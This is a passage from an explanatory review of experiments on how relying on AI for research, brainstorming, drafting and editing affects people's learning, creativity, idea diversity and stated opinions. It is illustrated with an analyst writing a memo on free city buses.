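GPT-4 Turbo and ChatGPT 3.5 are several generations old, so the exact scores may not apply to current systems, but AI stories were still similar to one another in later models. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (D K and Hatzel, 2026) tested ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. An automated judge compared a reference story with two others and chose the one with the more similar narrative. When one of the two came from the same source as the reference,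 the judge chose it 80 to 90 percent of the time for most of the larger models, but only 31 percent of the time for human stories. Asking for less typical stories and increasing the randomness of the output did little to reduce the similarity. Li and colleagues had somewhat more success when they increased randomness or gave each AI agent a different persona, but the stories remained less diverse than human ones.

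People do not produce more varied work in every setting, though. In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks*, Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues (2025) gave 879 people and GPT-4o the same short story, about a man who has lost his key, and asked them to elaborate on one another's versions. The people's stories stayed close to the man, his cat and the key, and were less diverse overall than the AI's. Networks that mixed people and AI began with low diversity but ended with the highest. The study measured diversity by word frequencies, which may explain part of the difference from Li's results. The starting point probably matters too, since people given a finished story rather than an open prompt have something to preserve.

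Both role experiments used short fiction by people who were mostly not professional writers. The raters in Li's experiment were not experts either, and Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which expert writers' stories got higher ratings than AI's. AI editing that improves an amateur's draft might make a professional's worse. A memo also has to be accurate, and neither experiment measured whether people noticed factual mistakes.

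Neither experiment included an unaided test afterwards, so neither can show what happens to skill. Li's contributors each did one step, for no more than 20 minutes. Hosanagar and Ahn measured what students could do without AI on the first day but did not ask them to write a third story without ChatGPT at the end. Even a third story would have tested only the effect of a single session. A student who outlines every story for a year and leaves the drafting to ChatGPT might become better at outlining, worse at drafting, or both.

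## Letting AI do the research

The story-writing experiments didn't include research, which a policy memo depends on. In some experiments, people who delegated research to AI seemed to learn less than people who searched the web. In another, students with access to AI learned more than students without it, and still led a week later.

### Learning from summaries and from links

*Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) reports seven online and laboratory experiments with 10,462 participants. In the first, 1,104 people imagined that a friend wanted advice on planting a vegetable garden. Some looked the subject up with Google and the others with ChatGPT, and then they all wrote their advice.

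Google and ChatGPT may have given people different information, so the second experiment kept the information the same. Each of its 1,979 participants typed one query. Melumad and Yun then showed everyone the same results, either as linked websites or as a ChatGPT-style summary. The third experiment, on advice for a healthier life, kept the platform the same by comparing ordinary Google results with AI Overview, Google's AI-written summary. Participants in the fourth experiment rated the advice that people had written in the third.

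*Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) found that people who read AI summaries spent less time learning than people who searched the web, and said they had learned fewer new things. They also put less thought into the advice they then wrote and felt less ownership of it. Their advice was shorter, less original and more like other people's, and recipients were less likely to adopt it. Later experiments gave similar results with topics that mattered to the participants personally.

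These are indirect measures of how deeply someone knows a subject. A person who feels little ownership of their advice may write three sentences about vegetable beds while knowing enough for ten. Hedrih points out that participants' pay did not depend on the quality of their advice, so they had little reason to write down everything they knew. The second experiment is good evidence that a summary changes what people do with a set of facts, but weaker evidence about what they would remember a week later.

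Adding sources to the summary did not solve the problem. In a test with about 800 people, ChatGPT included web links in its answers, but only about one person in four clicked one, according to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy*. Melumad explains in *Learning With AI Falls Short Compared to Old-Fashioned Web Search* that people who already had a summary were not motivated to dig further. She does not advise people to avoid AI answers altogether, since a quick answer is sometimes all they need.

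### The work of combining sources

Melumad and Yun think summaries lead to shallower knowledge because the reader no longer has to find sources and combine them. In a New Mexico State University announcement, Yun said that AI systems "don't just find information, they pre-package it".

Suppose the analyst reads two evaluations of free buses in the same city. One reports that ridership rose by a third, and the other that car traffic stayed the same. She has to ask how both can be true, and she may work out that many of the new passengers used to walk. She can then ask whether the same would happen in her own city. She might instead read in an AI summary that free fares raise ridership but do not reduce traffic. That would be accurate, but it would not prompt her to ask why.

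In *Cognitive ease at a cost*, Stadler, Bannert and Sailer (2024) measured how much mental effort such research takes. They randomly assigned 91 students at a German university to use either Google or ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. The students had 20 minutes to find out whether a fictitious friend, Paul, should worry about mineral nanoparticles in sunscreen. The students then rated how demanding the task was and wrote Paul a recommendation without access to notes, web pages or the chat.

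The ratings covered three kinds of load on working memory. Extraneous load comes from how information is presented, for example when a reader has to sort through irrelevant pages. Intrinsic load comes from the complexity of the material. Germane load is the effort people put into connecting ideas and understanding them.

| Average score | Google | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Extraneous load (1 to 7) | 3.96 | 3.00 |
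| Intrinsic load (1 to 7) | 4.43 | 3.16 |
| Germane load (1 to 7) | 4.79 | 3.14 |
| Relevant points in the recommendation (0 to 7) | 1.87 | 1.20 |

All four differences were statistically significant. ChatGPT spared students some irrelevant material, which should have helped them, but germane load fell the most. Once Stadler and colleagues accounted for germane load, the tool no longer had a significant direct effect on the number of relevant points. This fits Melumad and Yun's explanation but does not prove it, because the experimenters assigned students a tool, not a level of effort. The germane-load item that Stadler and colleagues quote also measures difficulty in connecting the central content, so a high score may partly reflect confusion.

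The study's measure of quality also has limits. A student earned one point for writing that the risks were low and could earn another for writing that they were high or uncertain. The score therefore reflects how many considerations a student raised, so a short recommendation with one decisive reason would score badly. The recommendations did not differ significantly between the groups, with 28 of 44 ChatGPT users and 24 of 47 Google users favouring the sunscreen.

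In both studies, the AI took over much of the searching as well as the combining. *Generative AI Steering and Human Authoring* (Momeni and Hoeber, 2026) came closer to testing the combining alone. In it, 36 computer science students searched a university library and Wikipedia for material on security problems in internet routing. They saved useful sources, which software grouped by theme. Half the students wrote their own notes on each group. The other half received AI summaries of their saved sources and could edit, reorganise and fact-check the summaries. A week later, all the students searched further and wrote down what they had learned.

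Students with AI summaries resumed work faster, beginning a new search in 55 seconds, compared with 95 seconds for the note-takers. Their final texts covered more concepts, but the note-takers explained more connections between concepts. This is what one would expect if combining sources teaches people how ideas fit together. However, the students could see their saved material while they wrote, so those with summaries could have taken concepts from the screen. With 18 students in each group, the study could reliably detect only large differences.

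In the second session, the students with summaries made an average of 5.4 corrections to them, about two of which fixed claims that had no basis in the cited source. The students caught some errors, but we can't tell from the number of corrections how many they missed.

### An experiment in which AI access helped

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) studied 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States. The students had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words. All received a short introductory text and could search the web. Contractor and Reyes randomly chose the laboratory sessions in which students could also use AI. About two-thirds of the students with access used GPT-4o through the ChatGPT account on their computer.

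Everyone then took a five-question test without AI or notes. About a week later, they answered ten new questions and wrote a second essay on the same topic, again without help. The lack of help, the comparison group and the delay make these tests better evidence about lasting knowledge than advice written straight after a search.

On the first test, students without AI access got 56.3 percent of the questions right, and access added 6.7 percentage points. A week later, the students who had no access scored 49.5 percent, and those who had been given access were still 5.1 points ahead. Scores varied less on the second test, so both gains equal 0.27 standard deviations. The gains amount to about a third of a question on the first test and half a question on the second. These averages include students who had access but did not use it. Contractor and Reyes estimate that students who did use it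 gained 10 points on the first test.

Some of the immediate gain may have come from cheating. Students who had been allowed AI while learning were 12.6 percentage points more likely to break the rules on the first test. Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating could account for at most about a third of the gain.

Graders rated the first essays only slightly higher when students had AI access, and the difference could have been due to chance. The second essays, written unaided, were clearer (by 0.30 standard deviations) and more relevant to the question (by 0.26). Their overall rating rose by 0.20, which was not statistically significant. The gain in knowledge was close to zero for students in the lowest quarter by grades or admission test scores and larger for most of the others.

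How students spent their time may partly explain the gain. Both groups worked for about 33 minutes. By their own estimates, students with AI access spent a smaller share of that time writing (down 5.3 percentage points from 53.4 percent) and a larger share reading and searching (up 4.4 points from 44.5 percent). The extra reading and searching came to only about a minute and a half, so it probably doesn't explain the whole gain. Students with access also enjoyed the task more. Chat logs show that 57 percent of them used ChatGPT as a tutor, asking it to explain concepts, while 31 percent had it draft text.

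Contractor and Reyes used a language model to sort the AI users by their conversations. Forty-nine percent worked with ChatGPT, mainly by asking for explanations, and 32 percent had it do the work for them, mainly generating text. The table shows the differences, in standard deviations, between each group and students who had no access.

| Outcome | Asked for explanations | Had text generated |
|---|---|---|
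| Essay quality, with AI | +0.05 | +0.54 |
| Test score, same day | +0.44 | +0.33 |
| Essay quality, a week later without AI | +0.22 | +0.02 |
| Test score, a week later | +0.29 | +0.19 |

Students who had AI generate text wrote much better essays with it, but they lost that advantage when they wrote alone. The comparison between these students and those who asked for explanations is less reliable than the main result, because students chose how to use the AI and those who asked for explanations may have been more interested in the subject. A week later, neither group on its own showed a statistically significant effect. Programmers show a similar split between those who seek explanations and those who have AI do the work.

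The students who had AI generate text also spent about 17 percent less time reading and searching than those who asked it for explanations. Having AI write the text can free time for research, but students may use that time for something else or finish early.

### Different results from different kinds of delegation

The results conflict less than they appear to, because the studies used AI for different work. In most of Melumad and Yun's comparisons, and in Stadler's, an AI answer replaced a set of sources. At Middlebury, students with access to AI also had a text and the web, and only 17 percent of them asked ChatGPT to summarise readings. Most of those who used ChatGPT still had to decide how the material fitted together. An explanation is also a kind of summary, but a student who asks why carbon capture is expensive has usually read enough to know that the cost matters.

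The experiments also differed in how much time people spent. Melumad and Yun's participants could stop when they liked, and those with summaries stopped sooner. Contractor and Reyes caution that their result is about learning per unit of time, and that students outside a laboratory may use AI to finish early. Differences in time can't explain everything, since Stadler and colleagues gave both groups the same 20 minutes. But they acknowledge that students using ChatGPT may have needed much less and had to wait for the remaining time to pass.

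The researchers also measured different things. At Middlebury, AI access raised test scores but had almost no effect on how much students thought they knew. If Contractor and Reyes had relied on students' own ratings, as Melumad and Yun did for some of their evidence, they would have missed the gain. Multiple-choice questions, however, may miss a loss in the ability to connect ideas. The second essays are some evidence against such a loss, since the prompts asked students to analyse relationships between concepts and the essays got no worse.

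The evidence on whether AI makes people's work more alike is also mixed. Melumad and Yun found that it did, while Contractor and Reyes found no change in the similarity of essays. This may be partly because the introductory text gave students in both groups a common source. Stadler and colleagues found no loss of variety either, but they compared only whether students were for, against or neutral about the sunscreen, not how similar their reasons were.

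The kind of work delegated may therefore explain the different results, but none of these experiments varied combining the sources and typing the draft separately. A direct test would give some people summaries and others the original sources, let half of each group delegate the drafting, give everyone the same amount of time and test them a week later. In *Exploring The Interaction-Outcome Paradox*, Divekar, Guerra and colleagues (2025) compared a language model with a search engine and found that the language model led to richer interactions but not broadly better learning. They had only 20 participants, too few to settle the matter.

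For now, the analyst has more reason to worry about delegating the comparison of her sources than some of the typing. She could read the main evaluations herself, ask the AI to explain a statistical method she doesn't know, and write a few lines on why the cities' results differ before she asks it for a summary.

### Reports from AI research agents

People delegate more of the work when they use a research agent than when they ask a chatbot a question. The agent searches the web repeatedly and writes a long report with citations. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity all sell such agents. The analyst could ask for a report on free buses and receive one without opening a single evaluation.

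*How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (OPPO AI Agent Team, 2025) analysed about 1,000 reports written by these agents and classified their failures into 14 types. The agents were worse at integrating and verifying evidence than at understanding the task. An analyst will find it hard to notice that an agent has compared sources badly if she has not compared them herself.

Citations are less helpful than they seem. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of these systems, describes a benchmark that scores a report's quality separately from the accuracy of its citations. This is useful because a report can score well on quality even when readers can't verify some of its citations. But both the survey and the benchmark assess what the agents produce, not what their users learn or notice.

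Checking a few citations at random is a weak safeguard. Suppose a report on free buses has 40 citations, two of which do not support the claims attached to them. If the analyst picks five at random, the chance that she finds at least one of the two is

1 − (35 × 34) / (40 × 39) ≈ 0.24

or about one in four. She would do better to open the citations on which her recommendation depends. Even checking all 40 would not tell her about an important evaluation that the agent had left out.

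She has to do some of the searching herself to find missing sources. *Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education* describes an approach in which students use AI to clarify a problem and suggest search terms, then use a search engine to check facts and revise their answer. Most people in Melumad and Yun's test ignored the links beside a summary, so she may need to set aside time to search before she reads the agent's report. Experimenters could test whether searching first helps by planting an unsupported claim in a report, removing an important study from it, and recording which readers notice either problem.

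## Taking ideas from AI, before or after one's own

When the analyst lists options for the buses, she has to decide whether to consult AI before or after coming up with her own. Starting from the AI's list may give her better options than she would have found alone, but analysts in fifty other cities may be starting from much the same list.

### Better stories that are more alike

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, tested what happens when AI supplies the first idea. They asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. One group worked without AI, a second could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and a third could ask for up to five. Nearly nine in ten of the writers with access asked for at least one idea. Another 600 people, who did not know which writers had access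 to AI, each rated six stories for novelty (how original and rare the story seemed) and usefulness (how well it suited its audience and whether it could become a published book).

| Compared with writers without AI | One idea | Up to five ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to the group's other stories (0 to 100) | +0.87 points | +0.72 points |
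| Similarity to an AI idea on the same topic | +5.2% | +5.0% |

All of these differences were statistically significant. The rise in similarity between stories equals about a tenth of the range among the unaided stories, whose scores spanned only 8.1 points on a 100-point scale. The last row measures anchoring, because Doshi and Hauser compared the unaided writers' stories with AI ideas those writers had never seen.

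The gains went mostly to people who had done poorly on a creativity test before writing. When they could get up to five ideas from AI, their stories scored 10.7 percent higher on novelty and 11.5 percent higher on usefulness. This brought them level with the most creative writers, who gained little. Writers with access to AI rated their own stories no higher than writers without it did.

Each writer could gain while the group lost because raters judged the stories one at a time. A twist from GPT-4 can seem fresh in one story even if other writers got similar twists, but someone who reads the whole collection finds less variety in the plots. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each person does better by choosing what makes the group worse off. A writer who refuses AI ideas gives up the higher rating, while all readers benefit from the added variety.

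### AI before or after thinking alone

Those writers could ask for AI ideas before they began, so the experiment cannot show whether thinking alone first would have made a difference. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared the two orders in *Timing Matters*. They asked 60 people to think of arguments for a health claim, such as the claim that excessive daytime sleepiness raises the risk of certain conditions. The 30 people in the AI-first group could use GPT-4 from the start. The 30 in the human-first group had to write and save three ideas before they could use it.

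| Measure | AI-first | Human-first | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of ideas | 3.87 | 5.57 | 0.063 |
| Similarity to the AI's ideas | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.006 |
| Autonomy (1 to 7) | 3.42 | 4.40 | 0.007 |
| Ownership (1 to 7) | 3.97 | 4.99 | 0.001 |
| Creative confidence (1 to 7) | 4.63 | 5.30 | 0.018 |
| Credit to oneself (1 to 7) | 3.37 | 4.27 | 0.029 |
| Credit to the AI (1 to 7) | 5.37 | 4.23 | 0.007 |

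A p-value is the chance of finding a difference at least this large if the order had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The difference in the number of ideas was marginal, and all the others in the table were significant. There was no significant difference in how varied each person's own ideas were (p = 0.189). Because there were eight comparisons, the results closest to 0.05 are weaker evidence than their p-values suggest.

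The number of ideas is also hard to interpret. People in the human-first group already had three ideas when the AI became available, while people in the AI-first group could use it to reach the required three and stop. The count included the AI's ideas, so it cannot show that the AI-first group had fewer ideas of their own, although the paper's abstract describes a reduction in "original ideas".

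The result for creative confidence (people's belief that they can come up with good ideas) is clearer. The AI-first group began slightly less confident (5.09 against 5.36), so part of the final gap existed before the task. But their confidence then fell significantly, while the human-first group's hardly changed. One AI-first participant said the AI produced ideas so quickly that there seemed to be no point in putting in the thought.

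Someone who took most of their arguments from GPT-4 is right to claim less credit, so a weaker sense of ownership is not necessarily harmful. It matters more if it affects what people do next. Qin and colleagues propose that thinking alone first makes people feel more autonomous, which increases their sense of ownership, then their confidence, and finally the number of ideas they produce. Their statistical model fits this sequence, but they measured the feelings after the task, so people may have felt confident because they had produced many ideas.

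Krajcer, Schut and colleagues (2026), in *The hidden costs of AI-assisted ideation*, had 35 design students generate ideas with and without ChatGPT. The students found ChatGPT fast and convenient but were less mentally engaged when they used it. The researchers suggest that lower engagement could reduce students' confidence, which could make them rely more on the tool. They call for longer studies to test this, since a single experiment cannot show such a cycle.

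Neither study tested the participants without AI afterwards. Qin's participants were also told not to worry about whether their arguments were factual, so the experiment measured how they came up with arguments, not how well they judged them. Experiments on medical diagnosis can measure judgment better, because each case has a right answer.

### Creativity after the AI is gone

In *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs*, Kumar, Jordan and colleagues (2024) tested people after taking the AI away. They ran two experiments with 1,100 participants in total, one on generating many ideas and the other on finding a single answer.

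In the first experiment, 460 people had two minutes to think of unusual uses for each of several objects, such as a tyre or a shoe. For three rounds, some saw seven uses generated by GPT-4o, some saw seven general strategies for finding uses, and the rest had no help. After a minute playing the video game Snake, they all worked alone on a new object. People who had seen strategies had less original ideas than people who had never had help (p = 0.009), and the ideas each person listed were more similar to one another. People who had seen GPT-4o's uses did not differ significantly from the unaided group on either measure. All three groups produced about the same number of ideas.

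In the second experiment, 640 people solved puzzles by finding a word that goes with three others, such as "book" for "shelf", "log" and "worm". For the first three puzzles, some participants received GPT-4o's answers, others received its lists of words associated with each clue, and others received no help. Everyone then tried two puzzles alone. On those two, people who had received associated words scored 10.6 percentage points lower than the unaided group (95 percent confidence interval 2.7 to 18.6). People who had received answers did better than the unaided group while they had them, but did not differ significantly from it afterwards.

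In both tasks, people did worse after guidance but not after ready-made ideas or answers. This is surprising, because in Bastani's mathematics experiment a tutoring system that withheld answers largely prevented the later loss. But Kumar's guidance was a fixed list that took time to read, and participants could not ask about it. People given strategies wrote fewer ideas while the strategies were available, so they got less practice. Lack of practice cannot be the whole explanation, since people given the answers to word puzzles had little reason to practise either, yet did no worse later. Kumar and colleagues also suggest that the guided groups may have been more tired or have come to depend on the lists.

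These experiments cannot show that creative skill declines over time, because participants used AI for six minutes at most and took the test soon afterwards. Doing the word puzzles is also closer to solving a problem than to choosing among bus policies.

A longer session had no clear effect on how people performed afterward. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling of Usefulness and Novelty*, had 36 people with some design experience create social media advertisements for 25 minutes with ChatGPT and for 25 minutes without it. After each session, the participants listed unusual uses for objects and solved anagrams by themselves. Their scores after the two sessions did not differ significantly. The 12 people who had never used AI for design listed more uses after the AI session (14.3 against 12.5), but the group was small and this was one of several subgroup comparisons.

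### Brainstorming a design and carrying it out

*The Double-Edged Roles of Generative AI in the Creative Process* reports an experiment in which 192 students designed a poster promoting a rural county in China. The researchers treated the 84 design students as experts and the rest, who studied communication or marketing, as novices. Some students had an AI image generator only while brainstorming, some only while producing the final poster, some throughout, and some not at all. Three professional designers rated the work from each stage on seven-point scales.

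AI helped both novices and experts during brainstorming. Students who had it only for this stage scored 1.3 points higher for novelty and 0.3 higher for relevance than students without AI. They also spent 7.6 minutes longer brainstorming, a stage that averaged about nine minutes across all groups. The researchers had expected AI to save time. Some of the gain in scores may have come from execution, because an image generator produces a finished-looking picture, while a student working alone might submit a rough sketch.

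When participants produced the final poster, AI still made novices' work more creative. Experts who used AI, however, took 57 percent longer than experts who did not, and their posters were about equally creative. Screen recordings showed that the experts with AI revised and redid more of their work. In a field experiment, a newer AI tool similarly made professional designers' brainstorming more creative but slowed their production.

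The researchers' explanation is expertise fixation, the tendency of skilled people to stay with methods that have worked for them. In chess studies they cite, most expert players chose a familiar five-step checkmate and overlooked a three-step one. An AI that builds a poster in an unfamiliar way disrupts the designer's routine. Experts may also do more rework because they notice faults that novices accept, although the researchers conclude that the field experiment rules out alternative explanations.

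*How Generative AI supports human in conceptual design* (2025), a smaller experiment with 20 novice designers, also found that AI helped mainly in the early stages, when people define the problem and generate concepts. The designers still selected and evaluated ideas mostly on their own.

For experts who want to save time, these results count against the usual advice to delegate execution. They do not show which stage an expert should delegate if she wants to keep her judgment, because the ratings and times are for work done with AI. Reworking the AI's poster at least uses her eye for design, which accepting its first concept may not do.

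### AI that asks questions and AI that rewrites

How the AI responds to a person's idea may matter as much as whether the person or the AI goes first. In an experiment reported in *Partnering with Generative AI* (Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel, 2026), 486 people had to find new uses for car features such as cameras and sensors. In three of the five groups, people first wrote a short idea. GPT-4.1 then rewrote the idea in one group, made suggestions in another, and offered facts, analogies and questions in the third. A fourth group could use an ordinary chatbot as they liked, and a fifth had no AI. Four people who worked on innovation at a car manufacturer rated the final ideas for originality and usefulness.

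| Group | Quality | Diversity | Ownership (1 to 7) | Mental workload (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.68 | 0.343 | 6.11 | 57 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 2.70 | 0.378 | 4.99 | 50 |
| AI makes suggestions | 2.78 | 0.333 | 5.24 | 58 |
| AI asks questions | 2.96 | 0.379 | 5.71 | 60 |
| AI rewrites | 3.11 | 0.309 | 5.03 | 41 |

Only rewriting and questions raised quality significantly above the level without AI. Rewriting required the least effort, but the ideas were less varied than with questions, and people felt less ownership of them. In the 20 conversations examined from each group, 90 percent of people in the rewriting group accepted the AI's version without developing it further. One person in the question group started with the idea of using car cameras for video calls, then turned it into a system for detecting threats after the AI mentioned that the cameras could work in low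 light and infrared.

Going first did not protect the variety of ideas in the rewriting group, where people thought of an idea before the AI did anything. In the story-writing chains, by contrast, human plans kept stories varied through several rounds of AI editing. The difference may come from how much the person decided, since people in the rewriting group could write at most ten words. Maier and colleagues set this limit so that the AI would do most of the creative work, which probably widened the gap between rewriting and questions.

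In a second experiment, 640 people invented products for university students, and everyone's first idea was limited to 15 words. Rewriting and questions again raised quality, and questions again preserved more variety and ownership than a single rewrite. But the question group's ideas were less varied than those of people who used an ordinary chatbot, and no more varied than those of people who chose among the AI's versions over several steps.

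There is good evidence that questions from an AI can improve people's work with it while leaving them feeling that the idea is theirs. Maier and colleagues did not test whether answering such questions gives people better ideas when they later work alone, and Kumar's results are a reason not to assume that it does.

### When AI ideas widen a search

People who favour brainstorming with AI can reply that a person working alone gets stuck on a few familiar ideas. Suppose the analyst would think of five options for the buses by herself, and the AI would list six, three of which are also on her list. If she writes hers down before reading the AI's, she ends up with

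5 + 6 − 3 = 8

options. If she reads the AI's list and stops there, she has six. The AI has widened her search either way, but in the second case she has lost two options, perhaps the ones that depended on knowing her city. Reading the AI's list first would cost her nothing if she still thought of those two. Qin's marginal result on the number of ideas leaves open how often people do.

The reply is strongest for people who would have had few good ideas alone, like the less creative writers in Doshi and Hauser's experiment. It is weaker when an idea has to be useful as well as surprising. In Fu and colleagues' study, clients and online volunteers rated advertisements made with AI as more creative but no more useful than the others. Clients complained that some were "too busy" or had text they could not read. An unusual bus policy would likewise be of little use if the city could not afford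 it.

It may also help to ask AI for a method instead of a list. Kellogg Insight's *When It Comes to Creativity, AI Doesn't Always Have the Answer* (2026) describes a class in which the management professor Brian Uzzi asked students for ten words as different from one another as possible. They spent about four minutes on their own lists, but when they could edit a chatbot's list, most stopped after a minute and changed little. Uzzi reports that scores rose sharply when people followed a chatbot's advice to pick ten broad categories and then a word from each. This was a classroom exercise, not a controlled study. Kumar's participants also did worse after seeing strategies, but both results can be true, since Uzzi's students still had the method when they wrote their lists and Kumar's participants no longer had theirs.

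Some people also make better use of AI ideas than others. Rice University's *AI tools aren’t a creativity machine on their own, Rice expert says* describes a field experiment with an organisation's employees, in which AI's benefit to creativity depended on habits such as planning a task, tracking progress and changing tactics. Fan and colleagues worry about people handing these same activities over to AI.

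How much AI helps also depends on the subject. Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, ran ten workshops in which 54 people listed the possible benefits and harms of two AI products. AI help improved the results for a chatbot companion but did little for a system that allocates donated kidneys, a subject that requires specialist knowledge. The analyst might therefore expect AI to help more with what cities in general have done about fares than with what her own city's budget and bus drivers' contracts would allow. Teams in the workshops also used the AI less when generating ideas than when grouping them and deciding what to do. Govers and colleagues recommend that in the early stage AI give hints rather than solutions, and only when a team is stuck.

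## Starting from an AI draft

After choosing among her options for the buses, the analyst still has to write the memo. If AI writes the first draft, it also sets the order of topics, such as costs before ridership, along with the claims, the recommendation and what is left out. She can change all of this, but the wording is easiest to change because it is in front of her. A missing section on bus drivers' contracts is harder to notice, because she has to imagine the memo she would have written herself.

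Fourie expects authors to favour alternatives that resemble the first draft, and adds that an AI draft also becomes a default. An author who does nothing now has a plausible manuscript instead of a blank page. Rejecting it takes effort today, and the benefit comes later. Keeping it can be reasonable, since a good draft that took no effort gives her less reason to go on looking, but it is a mistake if she stops looking earlier than she would think right on reflection.

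Fourie says nobody has tested this on scholars. Some of the closest evidence comes from a 1991 study in which Jansson and Smith showed engineers an example solution to a design problem. The engineers reproduced its features, including flaws the researchers had warned them about.

### What editors change and what they miss

In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2026) measured how heavily people edit a text when they don't know who wrote it. They had GPT-4o write a new abstract, or summary, for each of 45 recent computer science papers. 297 people with some training in computer science each revised three abstracts for an imaginary conference. Some received the published abstracts and others received the AI's. Participants could earn a $15 bonus if at least two of three reviewers accepted their work.

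Authors who did not know whether AI or a person had written an abstract changed an average of 310 characters in the human-written abstracts and about 63 fewer in the AI-written ones. They also rated the AI-written abstracts as more readable, and the more readable they found an abstract, the less they changed it. Authors with doctorates, however, edited the AI-written abstracts more heavily than the human-written ones. Hazra and colleagues suggest that experienced writers recognise patterns typical of AI prose, while others mistake its fluency for quality.

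A better draft needs fewer changes, so light editing does not prove poor judgment. After editing, reviewers accepted 71 percent of the AI-written abstracts and 73 percent of the human-written ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants also edited less when they knew that a person had written the abstract, changing 248 characters instead of 310, perhaps out of deference. The experiment contained no planted errors, so it measured how much people edited but not whether they fixed the right things. Participants were also summarising other people's research, so they had less to compare the text with than they would have had for their own.

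Errors are easier to study when a draft describes something anyone can see. In *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?*, Do, Mirani and colleagues (2026) had 30 beginners write audio descriptions, the narration that tells blind and low-vision people what is happening in a video. Each person described one short video from scratch and edited AI drafts for four other videos. Two of these drafts came from a bare instruction to describe the scene, and two came from a system that used professional guidelines and information about the video.

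| | From scratch | Weaker AI draft | Better AI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average minutes per video (easier videos) | 38 | 30 | 14 |
| Share of the AI's work kept | – | 67% | 93% |
| Added an instruction that both drafts had missed | 14 of 16 | 1 of 6 | 5 of 8 |

The last row concerns a cooking video that prominently displayed how much baking powder to add. Nearly everyone who wrote from scratch included the amount. The six people with the weaker draft were busy with many other corrections, and only one added it. The better draft saved a lot of time, but people who edited it still missed the amount more often than people who had no draft.

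Editors also left false statements in place. The better draft for a paper-folding video described a 90-degree turn of the paper as 45 degrees. Only one of 13 editors corrected the angle, although participants did correct a fold that the draft wrongly called diagonal. People could also improve the content and still keep the AI's wording. One participant added a missing action to the description of a scene from the film *Tangled* but kept the weaker draft's "the woman" for Rapunzel.

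The omission is better evidence of anchoring than the wrong angle, because nobody described the paper-folding video from scratch and some beginners might have got the angle wrong without a draft. But the omission involves only one instruction in one video, with few people in each group. Do and colleagues suggest that describers could watch a video once before they see the draft. Similarly, the analyst could list what her memo must contain before she reads the AI's version.

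### Essays that take a different position

The describers could check their drafts against a video, but people writing opinion essays have to check theirs against what they think, and a draft may be a poor guide to that. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 native English speakers in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write without AI and 55 to have access to GPT-4o mini, which they could use as they liked. Of the people with access, 28 either didn't use it or used it lightly, mostly for information or advice. The other 27 had it write much of the essay.

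An AI judge then classified each essay as answering yes, answering no or neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9 percent higher among heavy AI users than among people who wrote without AI. This is a relative increase, so if 30 of every 100 unaided essays were neutral, about 51 of every 100 essays by heavy users would be.

Essays written with the model's help also had about half as many pronouns and a third more adjectives, and heavy users relied more on statistics and expert opinion. These users said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied as people who had written alone and reported struggling about as much.

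Essays by light users resembled the unaided ones, but this does not establish that using AI only for advice is safe, or that heavy use changed anyone's position. Access to the model was random, but participants chose how much to rely on it. Someone with no firm view may be more likely both to let AI write the essay and to end up neutral.

*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by comparing two texts from the same person. In the main study, 1,501 adults in the United Kingdom each responded to three political propositions by rating their agreement, listing their reasons and writing a paragraph. An AI model then wrote a paragraph from either the rating, the reasons or the person's own paragraph, and the person edited it until it reflected their opinion.

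Writers changed the AI's paragraph only 23 percent of the time, and most of the changes were small. They preferred it to their own in 63 percent of cases, and in about half of those they said it better reflected what they thought. Convenience is an unlikely reason for the preference, since they had already written their own paragraphs.

About 10,000 readers then rated the paragraphs on scales from 0 to 100, without being told that AI might have been involved. With AI, writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident, and their paragraphs seemed 23.4 points more informative. Writers liked the idea of seeming more informative, but most did not want to seem more extreme. In a second study, Röttger and colleagues warned writers about such effects before they edited. The warnings did not change how often people edited or which version they preferred.

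Changing the AI's output worked better, but writers liked the result less. When software picked the version it predicted would stay closest to the writer's stance, the exaggeration fell by 55 percent. Writers then preferred the AI's paragraph 49 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent without this step. In the selected versions, writers also came across with less of the confidence and clarity they had liked. A writer who chooses the draft that sounds best may therefore be choosing one that overstates her view.

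Different instructions probably explain why AI made essays more neutral in one study and more extreme in the other. Röttger's writers had given the model a position to defend, while a person who only asks for an essay on money and happiness leaves the position to the model. If the analyst says she favours more frequent buses, the memo may sound surer than she is. If she states no preference, it may weigh every option without recommending one.

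### Writing first and letting AI edit

A common precaution is to write the text oneself and ask AI only to edit it. Abdulhai and colleagues tested this with essays on self-driving cars that 86 university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised the essay after receiving comments from an expert. The researchers gave the original drafts and the same comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. The students' own revisions showed what people would have done without AI.

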